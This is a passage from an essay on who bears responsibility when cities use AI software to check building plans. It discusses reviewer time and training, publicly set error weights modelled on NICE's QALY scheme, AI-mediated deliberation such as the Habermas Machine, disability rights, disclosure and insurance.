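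Reviewers also need to know how often the software is wrong about each kind of requirement, which Seattle's pilot report leaves out. Experiments that Green cites found that people use an algorithm's advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. A city could have reviewers rate the stairway wall before seeing the software's answer. This would save less time, but it would give the city an independent second opinion.

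Competence means being able to recognize a fault that the software has passed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases that are known to be wrong. The altered plans suggested earlier for testing software could also go into the normal workload, and reviewers would learn afterwards what they had missed. The results would have to be used for training and not to penalize reviewers, or they would soon start flagging everything. Skills can also fade, and if software does the routine checks for ten years, new reviewers may never learn to do them. It would then be odd to blame them for not noticing a one-hour wall.

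Reviewers need the authority to refuse in practice as well as in law. Every building official can reject a design, but each rejection hurts a reviewer whose manager tracks approvals per week. The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission, so people will tolerate some inconvenience, but they are less likely to accept a bad performance review. A fair department would look at how often a reviewer's overrides turned out to be right, and would protect anyone who held up a popular project for a good reason.

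A reviewer who had all of this and clicked "approve" without opening the drawing of the stairway would deserve blame, even though the software had passed the design. If the city hadn't provided all of this, most of the blame would belong to whoever decided how the review would work. The hardest case is a reviewer who knows that three hours aren't enough but signs anyway because everybody in the office does. That reviewer may not be to blame for the death, but is to blame for certifying a check that never took place. A department head who knew that the reviewers couldn't have done the checks, and kept collecting their signatures, would deserve much more blame.

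## How the public can set the values before AI applies them

A reviewer with enough time and training can catch a wall with a one-hour fire rating where the code requires two hours. But the reviewer has no special standing to decide how many homeowners the city should delay to catch one more violation. An elected council does, and it could decide this before the software runs.

### Publishing the weights

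In health care, for example, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses which treatments England's health service must fund. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health, and multiplies the benefit by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe. The larger weight applies when patients stand to lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95% of those they could expect without the condition. Until April 2026 NICE normally accepted a cost of up to £30,000 per QALY, so the larger weight raised the limit to £51,000.

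Anyone can check whether NICE applied these weights correctly, but publishing them doesn't make them right. In 2025, members of the public who had spent hours studying the scheme called the weights and cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked why there was no sliding scale. They had a point, because on the percentage test a condition that takes away 94% of people's expected QALYs gets a weight of 1.2, while one that takes away 95% gets 1.7. NICE had set the weights by redistributing the extra value it used to give to end-of-life treatments.

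*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, advocates and experts argued in public consultations over the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. The final formula weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years. A city buying plan-checking software now could not wait that long, so it would have to adopt provisional weights and set a date for revising them.

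### A sample instruction

A council might adopt the following table after a public hearing. The ratios are invented, and the thresholds come from the earlier formula for weighing the two kinds of error.

| Type of requirement | Unnecessary flags that count as much as one missed correction | The tool flags a design if the chance of a violation is above |
|---|---|---|
| Exits, fire walls, smoke alarms | 50 | 2% |
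| Accessible doors, ramps, toilets | 20 | 5% |
| Fences, front yards, garage sizes | 3 | 25% |
| Waivers and open-ended requirements | None | The tool refers every case to an official |

The instruction would also need some sentences about what the numbers leave out:

- The tool must flag any dimension it can't read.
- It may allow no tolerance on the width of an exit or an accessible door.
- Anyone who labels old plans to train the tool must label doubtful ones as violations.
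- The vendor may not change these settings without a council vote.
- Each year the city must test the tool with planted faults and publish how many it missed in each row.

The tool flags a café's front door if it calculates an 8% chance that the door is too narrow for a wheelchair, but it passes a garage when the chance of a problem is the same.

Few council members will know whether the ratio for access should be 20 or 5, but they can debate the choice in an evening if an analyst shows them what each ratio would do. Suppose that of 1,000 access checks, 700 have a 1% chance of a violation, 200 have a 10% chance and 100 have a 60% chance. With a ratio of 20, the tool flags 300 items and misses about seven violations. With a ratio of 5, it flags 100 and misses about 27. The higher ratio therefore catches 20 more violations, but it also gives reviewers 200 more flags to check, which takes less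 than seven hours at two minutes each. Applicants also lose some time over the 180 extra flags that are unnecessary.

This is the earlier argument that explicit weights justify delegation, and it still depends on the tool's probabilities being accurate. If the tool gives each of 700 items a 1% chance of breaking the code but 4% of them do, it misses 28 violations instead of seven. Nobody voted for this laxer policy, and only the yearly test would reveal it.

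### Leaving the choice open

A council choosing a rule may not want to fix weights in advance. Analysts can instead present the options and their consequences without recommending one, much as Minnesota's engineers left the acceptable level of risk to the state's policymakers. A language model could do the same for far more options.

Whoever chooses the options can still influence the decision, even if every figure is accurate. For example, a model might give a council three options for an apartment building: one stairway, one stairway plus $12,000 of smoke detectors in the corridors, or two stairways for an extra $350,000. The detectors look like the sensible compromise. If the model leaves them out, the council has to choose between doing nothing and spending $350,000. If the model adds a $150,000 elevator to the list, the members have to think about residents who can't use any stairway.

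Background information can steer people too. When NICE consulted the public in 2025, very few participants knew at the start that money for a new treatment comes out of other health services. Learning this made many of them more cautious about giving extra weight to severe conditions. An organizer could have got a different answer by leaving that fact out.

A council could reduce the problem by letting the firefighters' union and a disability group each add an option and describe it in their own words. It could also have the model describe every option by both the lives lost and the lives saved, since models' advice can change with that wording. But members will read only a limited number of options, so the council should know who shortens the list.

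### Citizens who advised on health

NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002 because its advisers were qualified to judge the science but had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values". The council's 30 members reflected the population of England and Wales and served for three years. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, they heard different views on a topic and presented their conclusions to NICE's board, which had to respond formally. NICE put the conclusions into a guideline for the committees that assess treatments.

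NICE's list of Citizens Council reports shows that the members took on hard questions, such as how to trade off equity against efficiency, which they considered in 2014. But the members only advised, which left the decision with a body that had to answer for it. The board also helped choose the questions, so it could avoid one by not asking it.

In a separate consultation in 2025, NICE commissioned four workshops, totalling ten hours, for 30 members of the public, 23 of whom attended all four. Many accepted from the start that severe conditions deserve extra weight, and they strongly supported counting prevention. They reached no consensus on whether to change the weights or whether a patient's age should matter. The workshops improved people's understanding of the problem but didn't produce a number that an AI system could apply.

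The government then raised the normal limit to £35,000 per QALY from April 2026. The workshops hadn't covered that limit in any depth because it was outside their scope. So ministers made the scheme's most basic value judgement, how much to pay for a year of health, without the participants' advice. That is proper in one respect, because ministers, unlike the 30 volunteers, belong to a government that voters can remove.

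### The Habermas Machine

Workshops like these are slow and expensive, and AI might let many more people take part. Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

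In groups of about five, each person wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated ranked-choice election picked the best few. The participants then ranked those themselves and criticized the top one, and the system revised it.

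Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats professionals. Discussion also brought groups closer to agreement. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions didn't converge. Groups did seem to converge when the human mediator wrote the better statement, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

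A minority could get more space in the statement while losing members. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. But in discussions that began with disagreement, the majority gained supporters about 30% of the time and the minority only 20% to 26% of the time.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. The results were similar, but the assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. A group that wrongly believed sprinklers never fail could therefore agree on a statement about stairways that was clear and popular but dangerously wrong.

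Critics have objected to the goal of consensus as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. The developers had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. But endorsement measures satisfaction, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports using AI in this way, calls for testing the quality of the deliberation instead.

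In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system did not ensure that its draft statements covered the full range of opinion. The model that predicts rankings may also misread people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. People over 65 were underrepresented in its training data. This would matter in a debate about fire safety, because all the victims Pew found in modern single-stair buildings were over 65.

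The same paper suggests that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine could then merge the tables' statements in stages. If 50 of the residents use wheelchairs and the organizers seat everyone at random, about 60 tables will have no wheelchair user and may never discuss door widths. Summaries can also lose minority views that somebody has expressed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarize opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions, and the models systematically underrepresented minority positions.

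*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran part of it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If these skeptics stay away, the assembly is no longer representative, particularly on how much to delegate to AI.

Replacing the citizens with AI agents would be cheaper still, but in one study the agents didn't deliberate like people, even when given different personas. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions between groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents argued as politely and carefully as people, but started with only about a third of the diversity of views. Their views then drifted further apart, whereas human assemblies usually bring views closer together. Their reasons and policy preferences became slightly more consistent, mostly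 on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. Flechtner also applies the criticism to the Habermas Machine, but it has less force there because the opinions come from people.

### Disabled people and majority rule

The U.S. Access Board, a federal agency, writes the guidelines that American accessibility standards are based on. Twelve of its 25 members represent federal departments, and the president appoints the other 13 from the public. The U.S. Code requires a majority of those 13 to be disabled. This guarantees disabled people at least seven seats, which ensures that the board includes firsthand experience of disability but is well short of a majority.

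Seats on the board also don't stop another agency from dropping the rules. In May 2025 the Department of Energy moved to rescind its requirement that new buildings constructed with its funding be accessible. It used a direct final rule, a fast procedure meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The National Council on Disability (2025), an independent federal agency, asked the department to pause. Opponents sent more than 20,000 comments, according to the American Council of the Blind's *Status on the Department of Energy's Direct Final Rule* (2025). The department postponed the rule three times, moving its start from July 15, 2025, to March 9, 2026, according to DREDF's *Tell the Department of Energy to Stop Attacking Civil Rights* (2025).

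Protest came too late to prevent another deadline from being postponed. In April 2026 the Justice Department gave state and local governments at least another year to make their websites accessible, four days before the larger ones had to comply. It said it had overestimated the staff and technology they had. Corbb O'Connor of the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota said that blind people had again "been told to wait", according to KIOS's *Trump administration delays rule aimed at improving disability access in schools* (2026). The rule covers local governments' online services, so a blind architect may have to wait longer for a permit website that works with a screen reader.

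Deliberation could make things worse for disabled people if a majority outvotes them. Most participants in NICE's workshops opposed giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups. They wanted to treat everyone equally, feared a public backlash, and thought the issue wasn't NICE's responsibility. A few younger participants from ethnic minorities argued strongly for it. A vote would have gone against them, and a vote on paying for ramps could go against disabled people, since most voters don't need a ramp yet.

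The usual answer is to exclude rights from the vote. A city council cannot legalize a café door narrower than federal law allows, but it could lower the access ratio in the sample instruction from 20 to 1. The tool would then pass any door that was more likely than not to be wide enough, so more doors would fall short of the legal width even though the law had not changed. A state could prevent this by setting a minimum ratio for access, or by giving disabled people's representatives a veto over any reduction.

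Someone who holds a veto on behalf of disabled people may not represent all of them, because their needs can conflict. A curb that slopes down to the street helps a wheelchair user, but a blind pedestrian may rely on a raised edge to know where the street begins.

### Disclosure and appeal

People need to see the weights and prompts an agency uses before they can object to them. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests that members of the public ask for this information when they comment on a proposed federal rule. His organization's questions to the Office of Personnel Management included which AI product the agency had used, what prompts staff had entered, what output they had received, and how they had checked it. An agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure, but it could still refuse to disclose the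 information.

Existing law requires only partial disclosure of how federal agencies use AI. A 2022 statute makes agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but an inventory can name a tool without revealing any prompts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies have to disclose the main facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. Ascher concedes that these requirements may not cover every use of AI. For example, they might not cover a prompt that only helped an official pick a rule to repeal. Skerry notes that the government has been unwilling to give details about SweetREX, the tool for finding regulations to delete.

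Skerry criticizes the White House budget office's April 2025 memo on AI for putting speed first. The memo does tell agencies to offer human review and appeals, where appropriate, for people harmed by "high-impact" uses, but it doesn't bind cities. Skerry wants complaint procedures, a human contact for errors, and public reports that compare AI systems with the human alternative.

A city could apply these ideas to plan review fairly cheaply. It could publish its table of ratios, its prompts, and a dated reason for every change to the checks. It could also cite a section of the building code for each problem the tool flags. Some designers would adjust their drawings until the tool passed them. The city could deter this by having people recheck a random sample of the drawings that passed.

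Appeals are harder to arrange, because the people who most need one may not know it. An applicant has reason to complain when the tool flags a design, but a future tenant never hears about a wall that the tool wrongly passed. The city could let a fire department or a disability group challenge the tool's settings. If the group showed that the tool was passing ramps that were too steep, the city would have to correct the setting and recheck the ramps it had already approved.

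### Accepting responsibility in advance

Before a city started using the tool, each party could accept responsibility in writing for its own part. The council would be responsible for the ratios, the vendor for reading the drawings correctly, and the head of the building department for giving reviewers enough time. The vendor would also carry insurance for deaths and injuries caused by its errors, whereas the vendor contracts described earlier shift much of this risk to the city. The closest precedent for this insurance is the coverage that Florida requires private plan-review firms to carry.

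An insurer would want to know the tool's error rate before quoting a price, which would give the vendor a reason to measure it. If one in every 10,000 buildings checked led to a $3 million claim, cover would cost at least $300 a building, about four times what Denver pays per application for its software. The city might then decide that the tool wasn't worth buying, which would be useful to know because somebody bears the risk even without insurance.

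Insurance would do less to improve accessibility. Excluded visitors can rarely claim damages, so an insurer would have little reason to charge more for a tool that misses narrow doors. The contract could instead set a fixed payment for each access violation the tool misses, and the city would spend the money on removing barriers.

Signing in advance can also become a formality, as the acting chairman's signature did on the letters ending the humanities grants. A department head who signs to approve reviewers' time should have to state how many hours each application gets.

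### What no instruction covers

All these arrangements face the objection that nobody can specify every value in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that their application is clear in some cases and doubtful in others, partly because lawmakers can't foresee everything that will happen.

The sample instruction can give conflicting results for a ramp that is both an accessible route and a fire exit. A 3% chance that the ramp is too steep requires a flag under one row and a pass under another. The council could fix that by applying the stricter row. A stairlift is a harder case because it lets a resident who can't climb stairs reach the second floor, but its rail narrows the stairway that everyone else needs in a fire. The ratios specify how bad it is to make a mistake about either requirement,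 but they don't determine which requirement should take priority.

NICE committees scrutinize how its severity weights apply to each treatment, and participants in the 2025 workshops valued this scrutiny. A city could similarly have its AI tool refer conflicts between requirements to the building official, who would decide and record the reasons. The council would read the record once a year. If 30 of 50 referrals were about stairlifts, it could hold a hearing and write a rule for them, and leave other kinds of conflict to the official's judgement.

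Despite this objection, the council can still use published weights, but some cases will need further judgement after it votes. In practice, the tool can refer only the conflicts it detects. If it misidentifies the stairlift as an ordinary handrail, it will pass the stairway, and the case will never reach the official or the council's yearly record unless a person rechecks that drawing.
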